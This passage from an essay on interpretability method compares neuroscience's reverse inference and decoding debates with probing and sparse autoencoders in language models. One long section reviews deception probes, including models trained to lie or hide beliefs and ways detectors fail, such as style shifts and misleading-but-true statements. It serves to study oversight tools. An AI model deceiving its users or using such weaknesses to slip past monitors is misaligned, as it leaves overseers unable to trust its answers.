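A method without labels still has the advantage that it can group texts in a way its user didn't expect. If no feature corresponded to deception, and the nearest ones combined lying with fiction and sarcasm, researchers would have reason to doubt that the network distinguishes deception as people do. A direction made by subtracting averages can't produce an unexpected grouping, because the researcher has fixed the two groups in advance. But researchers lose part of the advantage of working without labels when they search many thousands of features for one that looks like deception, since they know what to look for and will probably find something. The problem of levels of detail also returns, because a larger dictionary tends to divide features more finely, and the activations don't determine whether five kinds of misleading statement should count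 as one feature or five.

*Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a deeper doubt about any such name. It argues that a network constructs its own categories, which depend on the network's mathematical operations, rather than uncovering categories that already exist in the world. This is a philosophical position, not an experimental finding, and it would look less plausible if networks with very different designs arrived at the same categories. But researchers can reject part of it and still recognize that a feature matching a human word on every text so far may not match it on the next one.

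The labels researchers apply to a language model's activations also appear in its training text, a problem that doesn't arise with monkeys. A monkey never reads the word "decision", so its cells can't respond to the experimenter's label. But a language model is trained on many uses of "lie", "deceive" and "betray", and on descriptions of how liars behave. An activation that closely fits the label "deception" may therefore correspond to the word rather than to an act of deception.

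## Reasoning backwards from activity to operation

Suppose researchers have settled what counts as deception and have found a feature that is active whenever a model deceives someone. The same feature then becomes active while the model is negotiating a price, and an observer reasons as follows:

1. If the model is deceiving someone, the feature is active.
2. The feature is active.
3. Therefore the model is deceiving someone.

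Inferring the operation from the activity is deductively invalid, because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, since a sprinkler could have wet it. An argument that begs the question is valid, but its problem is a premise, such as the label. Here nobody disputes the label, and the researcher has to find out how often the activity occurs without the operation.

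Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for reasoning from brain activity back to a cognitive process. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of it in brain-imaging papers. In one of his examples, experimenters scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum when the rats suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the experimenters concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. Poldrack points out that such an argument would be valid if the region were active when, and only when, the process was taking place. But according to Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, many brain regions, perhaps most, contribute to several cognitive processes.

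### Broca's area and language

An invalid argument can still provide evidence, and Poldrack's proposal was to measure how much. If X is the operation and Z the activity, Bayes' rule gives the probability of X once Z has been observed:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the scan that the task engages the operation. The result, P(X | Z), is the posterior.

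Poldrack applied the rule to the common assumption that activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, means that someone is processing language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many reported activity within a 20-millimetre cube in that region:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
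| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.46%. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.0846 × 0.5) = 0.69

Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the Bayes factor, the number by which the activity multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. Here it is about 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention that treats factors from 1 to 3 as weak, 3 to 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong. A prior of 0.5 is also generous, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when their task was not designed to engage the process in question, and the prior should then be lower. If it is 0.1, the same activity raises the probability of language only to about 20%.

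The counts also undermine the forward premise that language processing activates the region, because about four in five language comparisons showed no activity there. Reverse inference can still work when activation is rare, because the Bayes factor depends on selectivity, meaning how much more often the activity occurs with the operation than without it. A region active in 95% of language tasks and 90% of all other tasks would be almost useless for reverse inference. If a region were active in 5% of language tasks and 0.1% of others, its activity would be strong evidence of language processing, though it would be inactive in most language tasks.

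Selectivity also depends on where researchers draw a region's boundaries. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres. The region anatomists usually label Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so an inference from "activity in Broca's area" is likely to be at the weaker end of this range.

All these figures depend on someone having sorted the comparisons into language and everything else. BrainMap's categories for cognition were broad, such as attention, memory, music and reasoning, and Poldrack considered them unlikely to match the organisation of the mind very well. A memory experiment that used lists of words presumably engaged language too, but it might have been counted in the second column. So the table gives the probability of activity in studies labelled "language", which isn't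 quite the probability of activity during language processing. The database therefore relies on the same assumed categories that led to the charge of begging the question. The second column also depends on what scientists happened to study. If they had run twice as many experiments on music, and music activates the region, the Bayes factor for language would have been lower even though the region responded in the same way.

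### Choosing a rival

The philosopher Edouard Machery defends reverse inference with a likelihoodist analysis. He argues that researchers should ask which of two rival hypotheses makes the activity more probable, rather than how probable an operation is given the activity.

Suppose psychologists disagree about whether people solve a certain puzzle by talking it through silently or picturing it. If a region is active in 40% of tasks known to involve silent speech and in 10% of tasks known to involve imagery, then activity during the puzzle favours silent speech by 4 to 1. It doesn't matter whether the region also responds to music, because neither hypothesis involves music. The comparison needs no prior, and it replaces the mixed column in Poldrack's table with one definite alternative.

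This approach can't establish how probable silent speech is, because people might solve the puzzle in a third way that would make the activity even more probable. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, discuss this as the problem of the "best of a bad lot", a phrase from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. They also distinguish a weak use of reverse inference, which suggests a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong use, which gives grounds for accepting one. In the weak use, the striatum result is a good reason to test whether rats prefer pups to cocaine by letting them choose.

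Machery's defence works well for laboratories with a real dispute between two theories. It is weaker for the informal practice that bothered Poldrack, in which researchers find unexpected activity and search earlier papers for a label for it, because they usually haven't named a rival explanation to compare with the one they choose.

### Markers and mechanisms

Weiskopf separates two aims that neuroscientists often confuse. In a predictive reverse inference, activity is a reliable sign that an operation is occurring, while in a functional one, it is a reliable sign because the region carries out that operation. He compares the predictive kind to using a medical biomarker such as haemoglobin A1C, which doctors use to detect diabetes. A1C rises because blood sugar is high, so it does not explain diabetes. Similarly, he suggests, a neural signature of deception might be good enough to use in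 court even if it plays no part in how the brain forms an intent to deceive.

The distinction became more important when neuroscientists began training classifiers on patterns across thousands of points in a scan. In one experiment that Weiskopf discusses, people chose freely whether to add or subtract some numbers. A classifier could predict their choice from two brain regions four seconds before they became aware of making it, with 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The experimenters concluded that these regions encode the intention. But a classifier can use any difference that helps to separate the two sets of scans, so its success supports only the predictive claim. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf mentions a study that could decode the processing of rewards from 30% of the points in the scan, which were spread over nearly every major division of the brain, and it is hard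 to believe that all of them do the same job.

The classifier's weights also don't show where the information is. Suppose one region's signal is a = s + d, where s depends on the task and d is a disturbance such as head motion, and another region's signal is just half the disturbance, b = d/2. The classifier can best recover s by computing a − 2b, which gives twice as much weight to the region that contains no information about the task.

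### Matching a model to a mind

Researchers also reason backwards when they compare whole systems. A network's activations correlate with scans of people looking at the same photographs, for example, and somebody concludes that the network sees as people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, put such arguments into formal logic. Let P be "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain data" and Q be "the model does what humans do". As they reconstruct it from published papers, the argument is

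P → Q; P; therefore Q

This form, modus ponens, is valid. However, Guest and Martin think no researcher would, if asked, defend the premise P → Q, that a model which matches the data does what people do. Researchers can defend Q → P, that a model which did what people do would match the data. But nothing about Q follows from Q → P and P, so the argument affirms the consequent.

They support this diagnosis by looking at how researchers treat failures. Anyone who accepts P → Q must also accept that "not Q" implies "not P". Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, such as labelling an imperceptibly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who see this usually say that the network needs different training or some extra mechanism, rather than concluding that it fails to correlate with human data. They therefore apply the conditional only when it favours the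 model.

Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look the same and show the same time, one driven by cogs and the other by a microchip. Studying the microchip would not reveal how the cogs work. Both clocks were built to tell the time, so they would agree whether or not their mechanisms were alike, and their agreement has a Bayes factor close to 1 as evidence for a shared mechanism. If both ran four minutes slow on cold days, that would be stronger evidence, because clocks with different mechanisms would be less likely to share that error. Similarly, when engineers have trained a network to label pictures as people do, its correct answers are weak evidence that it works the way people do, and peculiar errors that it shares with people are stronger evidence.

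### Lie detectors for language models

Interpretability researchers make reverse inferences with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. Most probes built to detect lies are linear. They compute a weighted sum of the activations, and researchers flag an answer when its score passes a threshold. These researchers can estimate selectivity much more easily than Poldrack could, because he had to rely on experiments others had published, while they can run a model on any text they choose and see which texts score above the threshold.

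In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published what is now known as the Apollo probe. They gave a model pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, followed by the same factual sentences, and trained the probe to tell the resulting activations apart. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, even though the probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens. When they set the threshold using whole-answer scores, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

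Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested several detectors more widely. They prompted 31 models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. They also trained 13 models to conceal something. One treated every user as female. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

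The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe's median was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained models. A "did you lie?" probe, which reads the activations as the model answers that question about its previous reply, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The best result on the trained models, 0.82, came from a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning. However, this detector had an advantage, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to check that the trained models held their hidden beliefs, and had discarded responses in which it showed no clear sign of them.

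The Apollo probe failed partly because its threshold, which was set on ordinary requests, was in the wrong place. Its scores on the trained models still contained some information about lying. Its AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on any threshold, was 0.75 on these models, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time.

Labels are a problem here too, as they were in BrainMap. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, so the paper also tests its probes on types of lie they weren't trained on. Cooney and colleagues found a more basic problem in one part of a public collection of lies, where an automated check disagreed with 34%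 of the labels on supposedly lying answers. The checker also makes mistakes, but with that much disagreement, a probe's measured error rate is hard to interpret.

### What else a probe might track

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations and found that they failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to find beliefs even if language models have them. If every true statement in the training set is also widely accepted, probable as text and typical of what a helpful assistant would write, a probe can separate true from false by tracking any of these properties instead of truth.

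von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set out to separate some of them. They had three models answer factual questions twice, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. This gave them 8,916 answers. In the first test each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character. In the second they placed the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. A third test set truth against compliance with instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, above "[11]".

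The table gives AUROC for the largest of the three models. An AUROC of 1 means the probe always ranked true answers above false ones, and a value below 0.5 means it tended to rank false answers above true ones.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo type | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
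| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception's scores were reversed on some of the other tests. This is strong evidence that the earlier probes had learned to detect partly obedience rather than only truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on additional examples in which the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score on compliance was to be expected, as they acknowledge. Its success with the characters is more impressive because it had not been trained on them.

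Still, tests like these can only rule out alternative explanations that somebody has thought of. On one of the other models, the "did you lie?" probe passed the compliance test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. It must have been tracking something else, which nobody has yet identified.

What counts as a failure is also debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant. They chose this definition for safety, since users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. But an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying, and someone who sees a role-playing model the same way would not expect a lie detector to react. Whether the model has beliefs of its own apart from the role is a separate question about what its states represent.

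Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception probes merely track entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Removing entropy's contribution changed AUROC by at most 0.004, so this explanation looks unlikely. But probes that scored at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the text's style changed, unless their training data had included varied styles.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions used to create the honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They take this to mean that the instructions capture an intent to deceive rather than any particular subject matter. The compliance results suggest another explanation, that such probes respond partly to the instructions themselves. Natarajan and colleagues recommend separate probes for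 separate kinds of deception, which seems sensible under either explanation.

Looking for a single signal of deception may also be a mistake. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction that a probe had used and trained another probe. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that separated deceptive from honest arguments, depending on the model. The model might store the same information many times, or the two sets of arguments might differ in many ways, only some of which have to do with deception. A probe for falsehood, however good, would also miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) showed that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

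### One deceptive answer in a thousand

Even a probe that tracks deception and nothing else can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, which is better than the corrected figure for the Apollo probe. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 answers divide up like this:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
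|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,094 flagged answers, 95 are deceptive, so a flagged answer has about a 9% chance of being deceptive. The Bayes factor is 95, far above the conventional threshold for strong evidence, but the probability is still only about 9% because it started at 0.1%.

Test scores don't reflect this, because researchers usually test probes on roughly equal numbers of lies and honest answers, and 99% of this probe's alarms would be correct there. For half its alarms to be correct when one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. That rate also has to hold for the answers it monitors in use. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds using ordinary requests, so a service whose users mostly ask for role-play might see many more false alarms.

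Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the probe is for. Someone looking for deceptive answers could read the 1,094 flagged answers instead of all 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. This is a predictive use in Weiskopf's sense, and it doesn't require the probe to reveal how the model deceives. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors could help in this way as one auditing tool among several, which they call the "weak hope". Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal" with 95% confidence, and they think current methods are far from achieving this.

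A second detector could make an alarm much more convincing. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, an answer flagged by both would have about a 90% chance of being deceptive. But two probes trained on similar instructions are likely to make similar mistakes. If both respond to disobedience, both will flag the same honest but disobedient answer, and the second alarm will add very little evidence of deception.

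## Information that can be decoded and information that is used

If a probe's score tracks deception and nothing else, the model's activations contain information about whether it is deceiving someone. The model might still not use that information, because the probe is a separate classifier and can detect a pattern that the rest of the model ignores. Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, when they began training classifiers on brain scans.

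### How a decoder works

Neuroscientists call such a classifier a decoder. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the method with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers in a scanner look at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the researchers select those in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. If they select N voxels, each trial gives a list of N numbers, and a linear decoder computes

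score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b

A positive score means one tilt and a negative score means the other. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the decoder sorts the training trials as well as possible.

A decoder's accuracy on the trials it was trained on means very little, because with 200 voxels and 40 trials, a linear decoder can almost always sort the trials perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers hold back some of the trials, train the decoder on the rest, and count how many of the held-out trials it labels correctly. They repeat this until every trial has been held out, and average the results. If the decoder gets reliably more than 50% right, the activity differs between the two tilts.

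Decoders can find differences that an average over a region would hide. If one voxel measures 3 and its neighbour 1 for a left tilt, and the values swap for a right tilt, the average is 2 for both tilts. A decoder can still distinguish the tilts by subtracting one voxel from the other. In an early study, Haxby and colleagues found information about faces in the visual cortex even after leaving out the area that neuroscientists regarded as specialised for faces.

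### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists go further and accept what Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum. It holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Here, a pattern represents information only if it carries the information and has a function in the system because it does so. The dictum therefore treats what an outside classifier can extract as strong evidence of what the brain uses.

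There is a reasonable argument that the brain could use any information a linear decoder can extract from its activity. If a brain stores information in patterns of activity, it must have some way of reading them. A neuron that receives signals from many others responds roughly to a weighted sum of them, which is also what a linear decoder computes. So another neuron could, in principle, extract the same information in a single step. Neuroscientists distrust more powerful, non-linear decoders because these might find information in a form that no neuron could read.

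Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too, because they exploit any difference that helps separate the conditions. Their main example is V1, where cells that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns. Physiologists understand fairly well how these cells signal tilt. Decoders can also read tilt from scans of V1, but nobody is sure why, since a typical voxel is wider than a column. Some voxels might contain slightly more columns of one kind. The decoder might also be using the way V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the striped patterns. If either of these last two explanations is right, the decoder gets the correct answer from a different signal than the one the brain uses, even though V1 does represent tilt.

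Ritchie and colleagues answer the objection that no good scientist believes the dictum by listing papers that state or imply it, including reviews by people who developed the methods. There is also evidence against a narrower version of the dictum that applies only to the regions where decoding works best. One study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, a region that specialises in motion and where most cells signal its direction. Poor decoding is also unreliable evidence that a region lacks the information. Recordings from single cells in monkeys show that some face-selective regions strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, yet a decoder could not identify the face from scans of the same regions.

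Defenders of the dictum can also point to behaviour. In one experiment, volunteers had to tell shapes apart, and decoders found information about shape category in two parts of the visual cortex. The information was clearer when the volunteer answered correctly in only one of them, the lateral occipital cortex. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better evidence that the volunteers relied on that region. However, a region can carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere, or that other regions must convert into another form before it can affect a response.

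The dictum is a claim about evidence, so calling it "false" may go too far. Information can't guide behaviour from a region that doesn't contain it, so finding it in a region must be some evidence that the brain uses it from there. The strength of that evidence depends, as with any reverse inference, on how often regions carry information that the brain doesn't take from them. If decoders can distinguish animals from tools in nearly every visual region, success in one region gives little reason to think that the brain relies on that region in particular.

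### Decodable categories and reaction times

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tried to separate the two kinds of information across the whole visual system. They reasoned that if the brain divides patterns of activity as a decoder does, pictures whose patterns lie closer to the decoder's boundary should be harder to classify, so people should respond to them more slowly.

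They used scans from two earlier experiments with 15 people each, one with 92 pictures of objects and the other with 118. For each way of sorting the pictures, such as animate against inanimate, 50 other people sorted them online as quickly as they could. The researchers then trained a decoder on each voxel in the brain and its neighbours, and recorded whether the decoder worked and whether distance from its boundary correlated with reaction time.

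In the first experiment, whether an object was animate could be decoded at 11,745 voxels, but distance from the classifier's decision boundary correlated with reaction times for animate objects at only 6,410. In the second, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. No voxels showed this correlation for inanimate objects in either experiment. Faces could be distinguished from bodies at 10,661 voxels, but only 226 showed the correlation for faces and none did for bodies.

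These gaps suggest, but don't prove, that the brain ignores the information at the remaining voxels. Grootswagers and colleagues warn that a correlation may be missing only because the brain reads its activity differently from the decoder. The second experiment also had just 27 animate objects, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. A correlation doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either. If colourful objects are easier to recognise, for instance, then activity related to colour could predict reaction times. The correlations were strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, which is reassuring because other evidence also links that area to recognising objects.

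### Neurons that seemed to track value

The decoders in these experiments at least found real differences between conditions. Neurons can also seem to be connected to a psychological variable when they are not. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) suggests that this may have happened with a widely accepted finding about the striatum.

According to a popular theory, an animal that keeps choosing between two actions, such as pressing a left or a right lever, estimates how much reward to expect from each. These estimates are called action values. After the animal chooses action i, its value changes like this:

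new Qᵢ = old Qᵢ + α(R − old Qᵢ)

R is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, a reward raises a value from 0.5 to 0.55. The more Q₁ exceeds Q₂, the more likely the animal is to choose action 1. Physiologists can't observe these values, so they estimate them from the animal's choices and rewards, then look for neurons whose firing goes up or down with the estimates. They usually count a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two values. By this standard, studies had reported that between 12% and 40% of neurons in the striatum represent action values.

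The usual test of significance treats every trial as a separate piece of evidence. But action values change slowly, because the animal learns gradually. A cell's firing may also drift slowly for reasons unrelated to value, such as the animal getting tired, bored or full. Two slowly changing series will often rise or fall together for long stretches by accident. A standard approximation shows how large the effect can be. If neighbouring trials have a correlation of r in one series and s in the other, and these correlations fade steadily over longer gaps, then n trials are worth only about

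n(1 − rs) / (1 + rs)

independent trials. When r and s are both 0.95, 200 trials are worth about 10. A test that counts all 200 will treat many accidental correlations as significant.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates changed by a small random amount on each trial. They compared each neuron's firing rate with action values from a separate simulation of learning, so any connection was accidental. They made the same comparison using real recordings unrelated to the simulated values.

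| Neurons | Counted as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that really followed an action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons that drifted at random | 42% |
| 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex | 36% |
| 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Neurons from the basal ganglia of rats in a different learning experiment | 43% |

If trials are independent, slightly less than 10% of unrelated neurons should pass the test. In the simulations, real action-value neurons passed no more often than randomly drifting ones, so passing had a Bayes factor of about 1 and was not evidence that a neuron represented action value. The result in the last row is a particular problem for the original finding because the basal ganglia include the striatum. Collecting more data would not have helped, because more trials increase the rate of false positives among randomly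 drifting neurons. With more trials, a smaller correlation is enough to pass, while the drift continues.

A better test compares a neuron's firing with action values from its own session and from the animal's sessions on other days, which change just as slowly. If the neuron follows action values, its firing should match those from its own session more closely. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to basal ganglia recordings in which an earlier study had reported action-value neurons. A standard analysis classified 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons, and the new test classified 3.6%. But the new test also detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that really followed a value, compared with 42% for the standard analysis, so its low count doesn't show that the striatum has no action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that the claim still needed a proper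 test. They had also been unable to obtain the raw data from the dorsal striatum, where other studies had reported larger shares.

Ruling out drift does not show which variable a neuron's activity tracks. An animal can learn to prefer the better lever without estimating the value of either, for example by adjusting a single number that sets the probability of choosing the left one. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose activity tracked this probability, and the standard method counted 38% of them as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing the left lever correlates with the difference between the two estimated values, so these neurons correlated with both values, in opposite directions. But because spike counts are noisy, often only one correlation reached significance, and the method treated the other as absent.

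One proposed test randomly mixes trials with different reward probabilities, marks each combination with a cue, and checks whether firing late in the session correlates with the sum and the difference of the two probabilities. A neuron that follows one action value should correlate with both, but one that follows the probability of choice should correlate only with the difference. In simulations, the test identified 32% of the action-value neurons. It also misidentified 5% of the choice neurons and 0.2% of the neurons whose firing drifted over time as action-value neurons. No analysis can exclude every other variable, such as the ratio of the two values.

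Other researchers have continued to defend the original finding, as in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021). *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that some of the 5,109 units recorded in the striatum of eight mice varied with estimated action values, and argues that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to create such signals. Stimulation can be better evidence than a correlation alone. However, values estimated from a learning model still change slowly, so the strength of such a result depends on how well the analysis protects against drift.

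### Giving a probe random labels

A probe trained on a network's activations can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the researcher wants to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* using ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. They trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags based on its list.

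Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can work out which word it is looking at could simply memorise the right tag for each. It would then get high accuracy even if ELMo had nothing to do with grammar beyond identifying the words. To find out how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example. They called this a control task. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them during its own training. They then defined

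selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the second could have reached its score largely by memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 80.6% on the random tags, so the extra units had mostly helped it to memorise.

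Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about a network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because real language isn't arranged like them. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so a probe can do best by memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap, called selectivity, ranked the probe worst in the comparison, although another test had suggested the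 opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, in a way that penalises complex probes.

Despite these disagreements, researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching with a given activation will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Drifting neurons pose a similar problem, with time instead of position in the text. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control, so they were detecting more than position. Their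 average advantage in AUROC was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

High selectivity may be a sign that a network's activations genuinely encode a property, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) holds, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property. Hu and colleagues credit two papers from 2021 with making this point for language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily indicate how important a property is to the model's behaviour. This is unsurprising in a transformer, where information from the input can remain in the residual stream through many layers because nothing removes it.

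### Training a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels. They are based on the idea that a network stores more features than its activation vector has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few at a time.

If x is an activation list, the autoencoder computes a second, much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. It then uses z to rebuild x:

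z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and f sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. In the standard version, training adjusts all the weights to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

as small as possible on average. The left-hand part penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the right-hand part penalises using many features at once. A larger λ produces sparser lists but worse copies of x. Nothing in this formula asks for features that make sense to people or that the network uses.

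Autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model name them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) collected up to 15 passages that most activated a feature and had a model write a short description, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of the model this description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it pick out those that did. They used its accuracy as the feature's interpretability score. A high score means only that the description predicts when the feature is active.

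### Features from a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on the network having learned anything. They made versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random weights. In one version, they replaced each table of weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and random models and had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder.

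With the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scoring method does not give high scores to everything, however. Scores fell to about chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never had the same input twice. The smallest models also showed a clearer gap between trained and random networks.

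A network with random weights scrambles its input, but it usually scrambles the same word in similar ways, so its activations still contain information about the words. An autoencoder could find a feature that is active on "harbour", and a language model could correctly describe it that way, even though the network couldn't write poetry. The description would be accurate, but it would not be evidence of planning or of anything else learned through training. Heap and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder might be accurately capturing the simple computation that a random network performs.

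Measuring how many different words activate each feature did reveal a difference between trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as they would if they corresponded to more abstract ideas, whereas in random models they mostly still responded to only one word or a few. The result shows that researchers need a comparison with a random network, and probably a measure of abstraction, before they treat a good score as evidence of learning. It does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless, and earlier work on chess had found that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

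### Random directions and unstable features

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all directions were equally common. So autoencoders can recover the true directions, but reproducing the activations well is not a reliable sign that they have.

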